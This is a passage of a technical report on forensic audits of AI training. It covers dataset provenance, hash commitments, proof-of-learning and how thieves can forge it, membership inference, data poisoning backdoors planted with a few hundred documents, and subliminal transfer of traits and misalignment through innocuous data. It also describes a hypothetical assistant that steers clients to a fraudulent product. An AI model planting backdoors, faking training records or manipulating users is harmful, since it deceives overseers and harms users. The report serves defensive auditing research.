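# Forensic analysis of training data and learning pathways as a safety audit for AI models

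## What is a forensic audit of a model's training?

A forensic audit of an AI model's training traces the model's behaviour back to the data, rewards and training steps that produced it, using evidence that other people can check. In most safety audits, auditors instead give a finished model a set of inputs and judge whether its outputs are acceptable. This can show that a model misbehaves, but not what in its training caused the misbehaviour or whether the same cause has produced other faults that nobody has thought to test for.

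A hypothetical coding assistant occasionally writes login pages with a weak password check. Its training text may have contained a lot of careless code. A scoring program in a later stage of training may have given full marks to any code that ran, whether or not it was secure. Or someone may have planted bad examples on purpose. The login pages could look the same in each case, but the repair and the search for further damage would differ. Careless code in the training text suggests weaknesses across many kinds of program, while a lax scoring program could have caused problems in any task it scored. Planted examples might tie the weakness to a trigger that no ordinary test contains.

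Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give several reasons why output tests leave such questions open. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers choose them by rule of thumb, which has proved unreliable for finding backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger in the input sets off). A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who can read the training records can trace a problem to a dataset or to a decision the developer made.

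### How a language model is made, and what the making leaves behind

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. The numbers that define the function are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. The computation runs through layers. In a simple layer, as Schneider and Breitinger explain in *Towards AI forensics* (2023), the program multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds some more weights, and passes the result through a fixed function:

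$$a = f(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, a list of numbers, $W$ and $b$ hold the weights, and $a$ is the layer's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for each input, so the activations carry information about how it processes that particular input.

Training is what sets the weights. The program scores how wrong the model's output was with a single number, the loss $L$, and then computes the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

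$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Whatever effect a training example has on the model, it has through a gradient. That is why tracing is possible in principle. It is hard in practice because huge numbers of examples push on the same weights, and the effect of a later example depends on where the earlier ones left them.

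Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and many developers add a mid-training stage on a smaller, better selection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example requests with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, without an example answer to copy. A program or a second model scores each attempt, and training uses this score, the reward signal, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

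*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists the size of the training data at each stage for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Researchers reran the later stages of OLMo 2's training for *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), starting from Ai2's pretraining checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training), and saved further checkpoints at fixed intervals.

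| Stage | What the model learns from | OLMo 2 data | Checkpoints in the 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next token in general text | 22.4 TB | Not rerun |
| Mid-training | Next token in higher-quality text | 5.14 TB | Every 1,000 updates |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 939,000 samples | Every 1,000 updates |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 378,000 samples | Every 500 updates |
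| Reinforcement learning | Scores on its own attempts | 29,900 samples | Every 200 steps |

The rerun pins each post-training dataset to an exact version and fixes the order of the mid-training files. It starts mid-training with the optimizer state, the running figures that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Besides the checkpoints, the record includes a log entry for every update. The log shows that the mid-training learning rate reached zero at update 23,842 of 23,852 and stayed there, so the last 11 updates could not have changed the weights. An inventory of the training data would still list the text from those updates, without showing that the model could not have learned from it.

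Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of record, because the model generated the text it learned from. A list of the 29,900 prompts would be of limited use to an auditor without the rollouts, each rollout's score, and the version of the scoring code in use at the time.

Ai2 released more material with its next model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of a complete "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and data point, along with the software needed to build the model. The paper presents this partly as a way to trace a model's written reasoning back to training data. The launch post, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, also lists training logs. Developers of the leading closed models keep most of this private, so outsiders can try out the methods on open models instead.

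### Three lines of inquiry

An auditor with such records can investigate a behaviour in three ways. The first is to trace the training data to find what the model learned from, where that material came from, who changed it along the way, and which examples contributed to the behaviour. The second is to compare checkpoints and read rollouts and rewards to find when the behaviour appeared and what made it more likely. The third is to study weights and activations to find what in the finished model produces the behaviour, and whether the same mechanism is active on untested inputs.

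None of these lines of evidence is enough alone. In the case of the weak password check, an auditor might find ten thousand careless login pages in the pretraining text, which proves little more than that the material was there. If the checkpoints show no sign of the fault until reinforcement learning begins, the scoring program becomes a more likely cause, but the reward may only have brought out a habit that the model had already learned from the pretraining text. An activation pattern that accompanies the weak checks could help the auditor find the fault elsewhere in the model's work, but it would not show where the pattern came from. The case becomes strong when the lines of evidence agree, and stronger still if the developer retrains the model without the suspected data or reward and the behaviour goes away. Researchers call this step counterfactual retraining.

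### Where the idea of AI forensics comes from

The name is older than today's chatbots. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, offered what they called the first working definition. They took digital forensics, the extraction and analysis of digital evidence to a standard that courts accept, and applied it to failures in systems that use AI. An investigation should establish the sequence of events behind a failure, whether anyone acted maliciously, who was responsible, and whether someone could have prevented it. (The phrase "AI forensics" also has an unrelated and common meaning, the use of AI to help with ordinary forensic work.)

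One branch of their scheme, AI training forensics, is close to this report's subject. It covers the training process, including a badly specified objective; the dataset and the history of changes to it; and the environment in which a reinforcement learning system trains, which they treat as the counterpart of a dataset. They also adopt a demanding test of evidence from the US courts, the Daubert standard, named after the case that set it. Under this standard, courts consider whether a method has been tested, has a known error rate, has passed peer review and is accepted by the relevant scientists. The error rate is the difficult criterion for AI, as later researchers acknowledge.

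Edwards and colleagues (2022) worked on a narrower subfield, AI model forensics, which deals with evidence in the model and its files. A year later, Schneider and Breitinger considered systems that are "malicious by design", whereas Baggili and Behzadan had mostly considered accidents and attacks on well-meant systems. Their example is a drone that follows the referee to film football matches, but whose vision system someone has trained to recognise one player by her shirt number so that the drone drops on her near the touchline. Schneider and Breitinger's two basic questions are whether the AI system caused the incident and why, and they expected to answer much of the second from training data. They point out that a self-driving car's data should not contain a picture of a person on a crossing with the label "accelerate".

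Two frameworks from 2026 organise the field differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises it by what an investigator can access, and *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) by where evidence originates. FALC, short for Forensic AI Life Cycle, sorts the traces an AI system leaves into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. The stages have no fixed order because Staeves and colleagues want investigators to search all of them in every case. They also object that the 2019 definition leaves out systems that worked as intended, for instance when used to commit a crime.

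For an audit of training, these are the most relevant entries in their list:

- Data acquisition: the raw data, notes from any inspection of it, server access logs, the system that generated synthetic data, and the negotiations and payments behind a purchase.
- Data preparation: the finished and half-finished datasets, the processing pipelines, traces of outside labelling work, and any AI system that labelled or added data.
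- Model development: the final model, its checkpoints, the base model it started from, training settings and metrics, the code, and usage records for rented hardware.
- Governance and quality assurance: design documents, test and audit results, backups and version history.

Much of this evidence is ordinary business paperwork, which influences how Staeves and colleagues assess existing forensic techniques. For each investigative question, they rate whether those techniques can obtain and analyse the relevant traces. They judge that established techniques can determine where a dataset came from. Detecting changes to the data requires adapted techniques in most cases, mainly because there is so much of it. They find no reliable forensic technique for determining how data or training settings affected the resulting model. They also criticise methods for explaining a model's outputs because nobody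 has quantified their uncertainty, which is the Daubert problem again. They advise starting with the documents and often leaving the model itself until last.

They also write that a training choice cannot reliably be traced back to an intention. Breitinger, one of the co-authors, had suggested in a 2023 paper with Schneider that data alone might be enough to determine malicious intent. The two positions are more or less compatible, because a crossing labelled "accelerate" in the training data looks damning by itself, whereas an odd learning rate may just be what worked best in a trial.

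It is unclear how well the framework would work for a training audit. Staeves and colleagues checked it against one real investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They found 30 AI-related items in the public files, and each fit into the framework. But nearly all were policies, procedures, sensor data and system outputs. None belonged to data acquisition, data preparation or model development, so the check did not test the stages that matter most for tracing a behaviour to its training.

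Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish forensics from auditing by timing. Audits are forward-looking and take place before deployment. Forensics comes after an incident, and its findings have to withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, calls for audits throughout development and deployment. The distinction matters less for the study of training, because training is already in the past by the time anyone examines a finished model. Reconstructing it takes the same datasets, checkpoints and comparisons whether or not harm has followed. However, investigators start with a known bad output to trace after an incident, while an auditor beforehand has only a suspicion, an odd test result or a developer's claim to check. The rules for collecting and preserving evidence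 are also stricter once a dispute is likely.

### Who can see what

Casper and colleagues define the usual terms for an auditor's access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between. They add a category of their own, outside-the-box access, which covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, documentation, training settings and the findings of internal tests.

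Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show what difference access makes. A financial advice firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a false entry in the assistant's document store, hidden instructions in its input, a model update, or a weak check on transactions.

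The model's developer has the weights and the fine-tuning data. It links the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence, using training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each example contributed. The firm has logs, prompts, the document store and records of the assistant's actions, but it cannot inspect the model. It can show with medium confidence that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. The regulator has only the outputs and what the firm provides, and the developer has already updated the model by the time the regulator starts work. The regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harm on a stand-in model, but it cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in what went into it.

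The paper assigned these confidence grades to an invented case, and it warns that attribution can indicate a cause but does not automatically prove it. Real cases have the same basic problem, though. Training data and its history are the most stable evidence and often the most informative, but they are usually held by the original developer, and outsiders rarely get to see them. The developer may also have the most to lose from the findings.

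Reports of access need careful reading because the same words refer to different things. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with *Frontier AI Auditing* about chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer.

| Source | Grey-box access includes | Training data counts as |
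|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Some internals, such as activations or output probabilities | Outside-the-box |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Chain-of-thought, output probabilities, some activations | Outside-the-box in its table of access levels, white-box in its glossary |
| Charnock and colleagues | Some internals; chain-of-thought falls under black-box | "Model information", separate from model access |
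| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Logs, prompts, document stores; no internals | White-box |
| Schneider and Breitinger | A compiled model whose memory the investigator can watch | A separate type of evidence |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as covering the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. An auditor could therefore have full white-box access in this sense without seeing any training examples. Charnock and colleagues avoid this confusion by grading access to the model separately from information about it. Their highest level combines white-box access with comprehensive information, but they designed it for tests of dangerous capabilities, and an auditor may learn much less from information about the training data than from the data itself.

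## Can an auditor establish what a model was trained on?

A developer who opens its records to an auditor will usually start with a list of datasets, perhaps with notes on where each one came from. The auditor has to check the list, since a developer can leave off a dataset it wants to hide. Even an accurate list doesn't establish that the data are safe. Checking the list has become far more practical since 2021, at least for pretraining. Judging whether the data are safe looks harder than it did, because experiments from 2025 found that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a model, and that data with nothing visibly wrong can pass on an unwanted trait.

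### What the records contain

The best-known format for describing a dataset is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection process and recommended uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the standard questions: who created the dataset and on whose behalf, who paid for it, whether it holds every possible instance or only a sample, and whether data about people came from them directly or from third parties. The paper finds that the format already covers part of what a security reviewer needs, and proposes only a few extra questions.

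A lineage manifest lists the files that went into training, the source of each, and every operation that changed them, such as filtering or removing duplicates. An auditor can use it to trace a training file back to the raw material. However, it seldom gives reasons for the operations. A manifest might show that a filter removed 4% of a web crawl, but not why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the datasheet should record such decisions, so that the next user does not have to reconstruct them from the lineage graph. It also argues that no organisation should admit a training dataset to its registry without a datasheet.

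Many datasets have circulated with poor records. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the sources, licences and conditions of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections, all widely used for instruction or alignment fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites that audit as evidence that ambiguous or missing metadata undermine compliance and reproducibility. A dataset's licence is one of the easier facts to establish, because its creator normally wants people to know it, so records of which model wrote the answers or which contractor labelled them are unlikely to be better than licence records. A language model can help fill in missing provenance, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that it may invent an origin or confirm the one the auditor already suspected.

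### Checking that the records are true

The simplest check relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A developer can use this to commit to a dataset:

1. Before training, the developer computes the hash of every document.
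2. The developer joins these hashes in order and hashes the result, which gives one short fingerprint for the whole dataset.
3. The developer deposits the fingerprint with the auditor or publishes it, which fixes the date.
4. When the audit begins, the developer hands over the documents and the auditor repeats the calculation. If anyone has added, removed or altered a document, the fingerprints will not match.

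The developer can also hash the documents' hashes in pairs, hash those results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash, the root, remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove that one document belongs to the dataset without showing the others. For a billion documents, the proof takes about 30 hashes.

This establishes that the dataset has not changed since the deposit, but not that the developer trained the model on it. A developer could deposit the fingerprint of a clean dataset and train on something else, so the auditor also needs evidence linking the data to the weights.

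Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a link for a different purpose. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it. During training, the owner saves checkpoints and logs which examples went into each batch. A verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each to the next, and compares the results with the saved weights. Differences between chips mean that the two never agree exactly, so the test allows a tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition as

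$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\, g(\theta_i, \hat{x}_i)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_{i+1}$ are consecutive saved weights, $\hat{x}_i$ is the logged data, $g$ is the training procedure, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a training path to stolen weights would not save a thief any computation, because working backwards from the finished model takes at least as much as training it. Other researchers soon found ways around this, described in papers such as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). A thief can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the target, and can also manufacture or reorder training examples so that each step pushes the weights in the direction the thief wants.

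Jia and colleagues considered a thief who wants to spend less than the cost of training, but an audit also has to deal with a developer who might be willing to spend more to hide a dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over a training transcript, consisting of the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier looks for signs that it is false.

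Their defence against manufactured examples is a neat use of the hashed manifest. The developer computes

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents, the circles mean joining strings end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number of the developer's choice. The result $s$ seeds the random number generators that set both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer alters a single document, the order of everything changes. The developer therefore cannot design an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because nobody knows what the weights will be when that example's turn comes.

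The next check uses a side effect of training. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than comparable ones it has not. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document $d$ at checkpoint $W$ by subtracting the model's loss on $d$ from its average loss on documents held back from training:

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

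In an honest transcript, this number peaks at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on $d$, then slowly declines. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and faked transcripts in several ways. When they joined two unrelated runs, the second run's checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. When they filled a gap with averages of the checkpoints on either side, the peaks were missing. The test also detected when 5% of a segment's data was left out. It needs only 1% of the training data, and the checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. Similar patterns appeared in the open Pythia models and were clearer in larger models, up to a billion weights.

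The memory test cannot detect undeclared data, because the verifier cannot measure the model's memory of documents the verifier doesn't know about. Repeating a segment of training can reveal such data. In the experiments, it detected the addition of 5% extra data from a different source (program code) to a single segment. But repeating training takes a lot of compute, and the verifier has to choose the right segments. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would go undetected, and that the method cannot yet find inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates the data during training.

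*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this gap with a log that records every training step as it happens. Each entry holds hashes of the batch and the optimizer state, and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. Each entry is signed and linked to the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain from that point on. Software then replays a random sample of the steps. If each step is sampled with probability $p$, the chance that the sample misses all $k$ dishonest steps is $(1-p)^k$. With a 1% sample, that chance is 37% for 100 dishonest steps and less than 1% for 500.

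In Liu and Sharma's tests, their method caught additions, removals and substitutions with near certainty at the amounts known to poison a model, while the method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably catch additions. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long as without the log. This is a considerable advance for auditing pretraining. However, they spread the changes evenly over the training run, and changes packed into a few steps would be much more likely to fall outside the sample. The practical version also depends on a sealed program running on the developer's own machines, which they assume the developer cannot forge or alter.

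Some cryptographers want audits that don't require trust or showing anyone the data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later runs calculations on both at an auditor's request. The obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, which is 200 times smaller than the largest model in their own tests.

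Even a perfect proof of what a model was trained on would not show whether the data was poisoned. If an attacker slips documents into a web crawl and an honest developer trains on them, every hash will still match.

### Testing the model for traces of a text

Outsiders who have neither the training records nor the data sometimes try to infer what a model was trained on from the model itself. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the task as determining whether a given record was in the training set, using only black-box access to the model. They trained a second model to recognise how the target's predictions differ between inputs it was trained on and inputs it was not, and showed that this method could work against classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. For a language model, the usual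 clue is that it assigns higher probability to text it was trained on.

The clue is weak in a large language model. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes this to the scale of the training data and to the overlap between texts inside and outside it. A news story missing from the training data may differ by only a few words from ten versions that are in it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often wrongly flag such near neighbours as training data. They imagine an auditor who accuses a company in court of using sensitive records. The company could discredit the auditor by showing that the same test also flags similar records it did not use.

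Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference also has a logical flaw, which better tests would not fix. Convincing evidence needs a false positive rate, meaning how often the test would flag this text in a model that had never seen it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the text, which is far too expensive for a large model, and outsiders do not know what else was in the training set.

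Zhang and colleagues suggest sounder methods for people who want to protect their own work. An owner can plant a randomly chosen string, called a canary, before publication, and the other strings that could have been chosen then provide the missing comparison. A watermark in the text can serve the same purpose. The accuser can also get the model to reproduce a passage so long and specific that chance is not a plausible explanation. None of these methods would help much if the author took no precautions and the model cannot recite the document.

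Their objection matters much less when the auditor has the developer's checkpoints. The memory test of Choi and colleagues is also a form of membership inference, but it compares the same model before and after it saw the text, and compares the text with a random sample held back from training, so an auditor can estimate the false positive rate. The OLMo 2 rerun for *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* provides the same kind of material. Work by Kuditipudi and colleagues from 2025, which Liu and Sharma cite, relies on the fact that language models retain some information about the rough order in which they saw their data. If a developer shuffled the data at random, a close match with that order would be hard to attribute to chance, though it would be weak evidence about any one document.

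### Searching the corpus

An auditor who has the training data can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built by Ai2 for tracing a model's outputs back to trillions of training tokens. The tool looks for passages of an answer that also appear word for word in the corpus. It uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows. Sorting keeps the search fast because the number of lookups grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size.

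*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the procedure with a model's short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The tool splits the biography into tokens and, from each token that begins a word, finds the longest run of text that occurs somewhere in the corpus. It then adjusts the ends of each match to avoid cutting through words, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. One surviving match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". The break between them suggests that no document contained the whole sentence in that form, and that the model combined pieces that could have come from different places.

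Such a match shows that the words were available to the model, but not that the model learned them from this document. Thousands of pages mention the same song contest, so deleting the matched one might change nothing. The model might even have seen the matched text when it could not learn from it, as in the final mid-training updates of the OLMo 2 rerun. The next section covers methods for measuring how much an example contributed.

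A search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how well search methods trace code to its source after its identifiers (the names programmers give to variables and functions) have been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than another method, HST, on a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appears. Each changed name breaks the match, and the remaining fragments occur in many other documents. If a coding assistant learned a weak password check from one tutorial but used its own variable names, the tutorial could therefore be very hard to find this way.

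Despite these limits, search is a good way to test a specific suspicion. An auditor who has a trigger phrase, a suspicious web address or a distinctive error can check whether it appears in the corpus and how often. It is difficult, though, to know what to search for.

### A few hundred documents among billions of words

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The study pretrained 72 models on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Researchers who studied poisoning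 had for years assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 would be poisoned, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any. A sampling plan that works well for estimating how much toxic or copyrighted text a corpus contains would therefore very likely miss the poisoned documents.

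The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two further sets of experiments. In one, the poisoned model switched from English to German. In the other, which used fine-tuning, it complied with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, but how much depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. It is unclear how far these results extend to models much larger than 13 billion weights. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and automated filters may well catch documents that teach it. A subtler attack could use documents that read normally.

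Provenance can narrow the search for poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues identify the public web and outside contractors as possible sources of poison. An auditor who knows which parts of the corpus outsiders could edit, and when the developer downloaded them, has much less to search than one who starts with the whole corpus. But the search still depends on a dangerous document containing something a searcher could recognise.

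### Traits that pass through innocuous data

Much training data now comes from other models. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that such data can carry traits that no reader would notice, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a hidden instruction, such as to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the instruction, and ask the student to name its favourite animal. In the original experiment, students trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud and colleagues also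 found that a teacher fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model could pass on a preference through ordinary prose whose meaning was fixed. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a preference for an animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. Among student models trained on the remaining paraphrases, preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. The effects for wolves and elephants were small, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the dolphin-preferring teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose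 by 18.1 points, although an auditor reading that dataset would have expected it to fall.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student were the same model, but not when the two had started from different random weights. They also explained this mathematically. Under suitable conditions, a gradient step towards the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. This was reassuring for audits because a developer could avoid the problem by generating data with an unrelated model.

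Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) weaken that reassurance in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They ran the number experiment on thousands of students, using small open models whose starting weights, data order and training text they could vary separately. The table gives the share of runs in which the student favoured the animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical size of the gain in those runs.

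| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

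The effect is stronger and more frequent when models share an origin, but it can occur without one. Between Pythia models that shared only their design and corpus, the typical gain was tiny, but one pair showed a gain of 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that a shared origin matters because much of the signal depends on internal directions specific to one model. Richer text may carry the effect between models more easily than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers carried biases between model families, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data.

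Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments the effect was strongest at intermediate add-on sizes and vanished when they trained every weight. It also depended on context. A student trained with one standard instruction at the top of its prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present, and in about 13% when it was missing, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. This suggests that an audit can miss a real trait if it tests the student under the wrong instruction. Tang and colleagues got transfer while training every weight, though in a model with only 160 million weights. So LoRA is not the whole explanation, but accidental transfer may well be weaker than the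 headline figures, which come from experiments designed to produce transfer.

Detection may improve. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A statistical comparison with a neutral model's output might therefore reveal something that reading the data would not. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and blocks such transfer without harming the student's performance, in tests on datasets its developers made for the purpose.

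### What to find out about the models that wrote the data

Because the text alone can look clean, Gisler and colleagues sensibly suggest tracking its provenance and testing the model that generated it. In their experiment, however, the teacher was an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano that showed a preference for dolphins only because of a hidden instruction, so a test without that instruction would have missed the preference. The auditor therefore needs the exact prompts and settings used to generate the data, as well as the model's name and version.

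The teacher's training data also affect how strongly a preference transfers to the student. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about as strong but made the student's much weaker. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. A behavioural test of the teacher would therefore have given a misleading estimate of how much of the preference it passed on.

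The auditor also has to look beyond the immediate teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains in which each model is trained on the filtered output of the one before, and all three chains still showed the original trait after ten generations. The manifest for a synthetic dataset should therefore list every ancestor model, with its base model, version and relation to the model under audit. If any ancestor shares an origin with the model under audit, the auditor should investigate further.

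Some training produces no teacher-written text for an auditor to inspect. Tang and colleagues also used a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. They screened the student's text for references to the animal, but the student still picked up the teacher's preference for it. Developers increasingly use this kind of training after pretraining. To see what the student learned from, an auditor would need the teacher's weights or a log of its probabilities, as well as the text.

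## Which training examples caused a behaviour?

Researchers use training data attribution to try to measure how a training example affected a model's behaviour. They define the effect as how the behaviour would differ if the developer had trained the same model in the same way but without that example. Resemblance to the output is an unreliable sign of this effect, because a document can match the output word for word without having affected it, and a list of numbers that looks meaningless can change the model's preferences.

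An auditor could test whether a training example caused a behaviour by retraining the model without it, but this is practical for only a few examples. The preference data for OLMo 2 alone contain 378,000 pairs of answers, so testing each pair would take 378,000 training runs. Attribution methods instead estimate what retraining would show and rank the examples by that estimate. The estimates can be nearly exact for small models but are rough for language models. Even so, several experiments from 2026 found that these methods can pick out fine-tuning data whose removal weakens a harmful behaviour. None of those experiments removed anything from the pretraining data, which is far larger.

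### Estimating the effect of removing one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied an older statistical technique to modern machine learning. It starts from the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, which minimise the summed loss over all the training examples. To remove an example $z$ gradually, subtract a fraction $\epsilon$ of its loss from the sum and fit again:

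$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_i L(z_i, \theta) - \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)\Big]$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the full dataset is in place, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the example has gone. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\sum_i \nabla L(z_i, \theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

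$$H\, \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. This equation gives the rate at which the weights start to move when the example begins to disappear. The approximation assumes that the same rate holds all the way to $\epsilon = 1$:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

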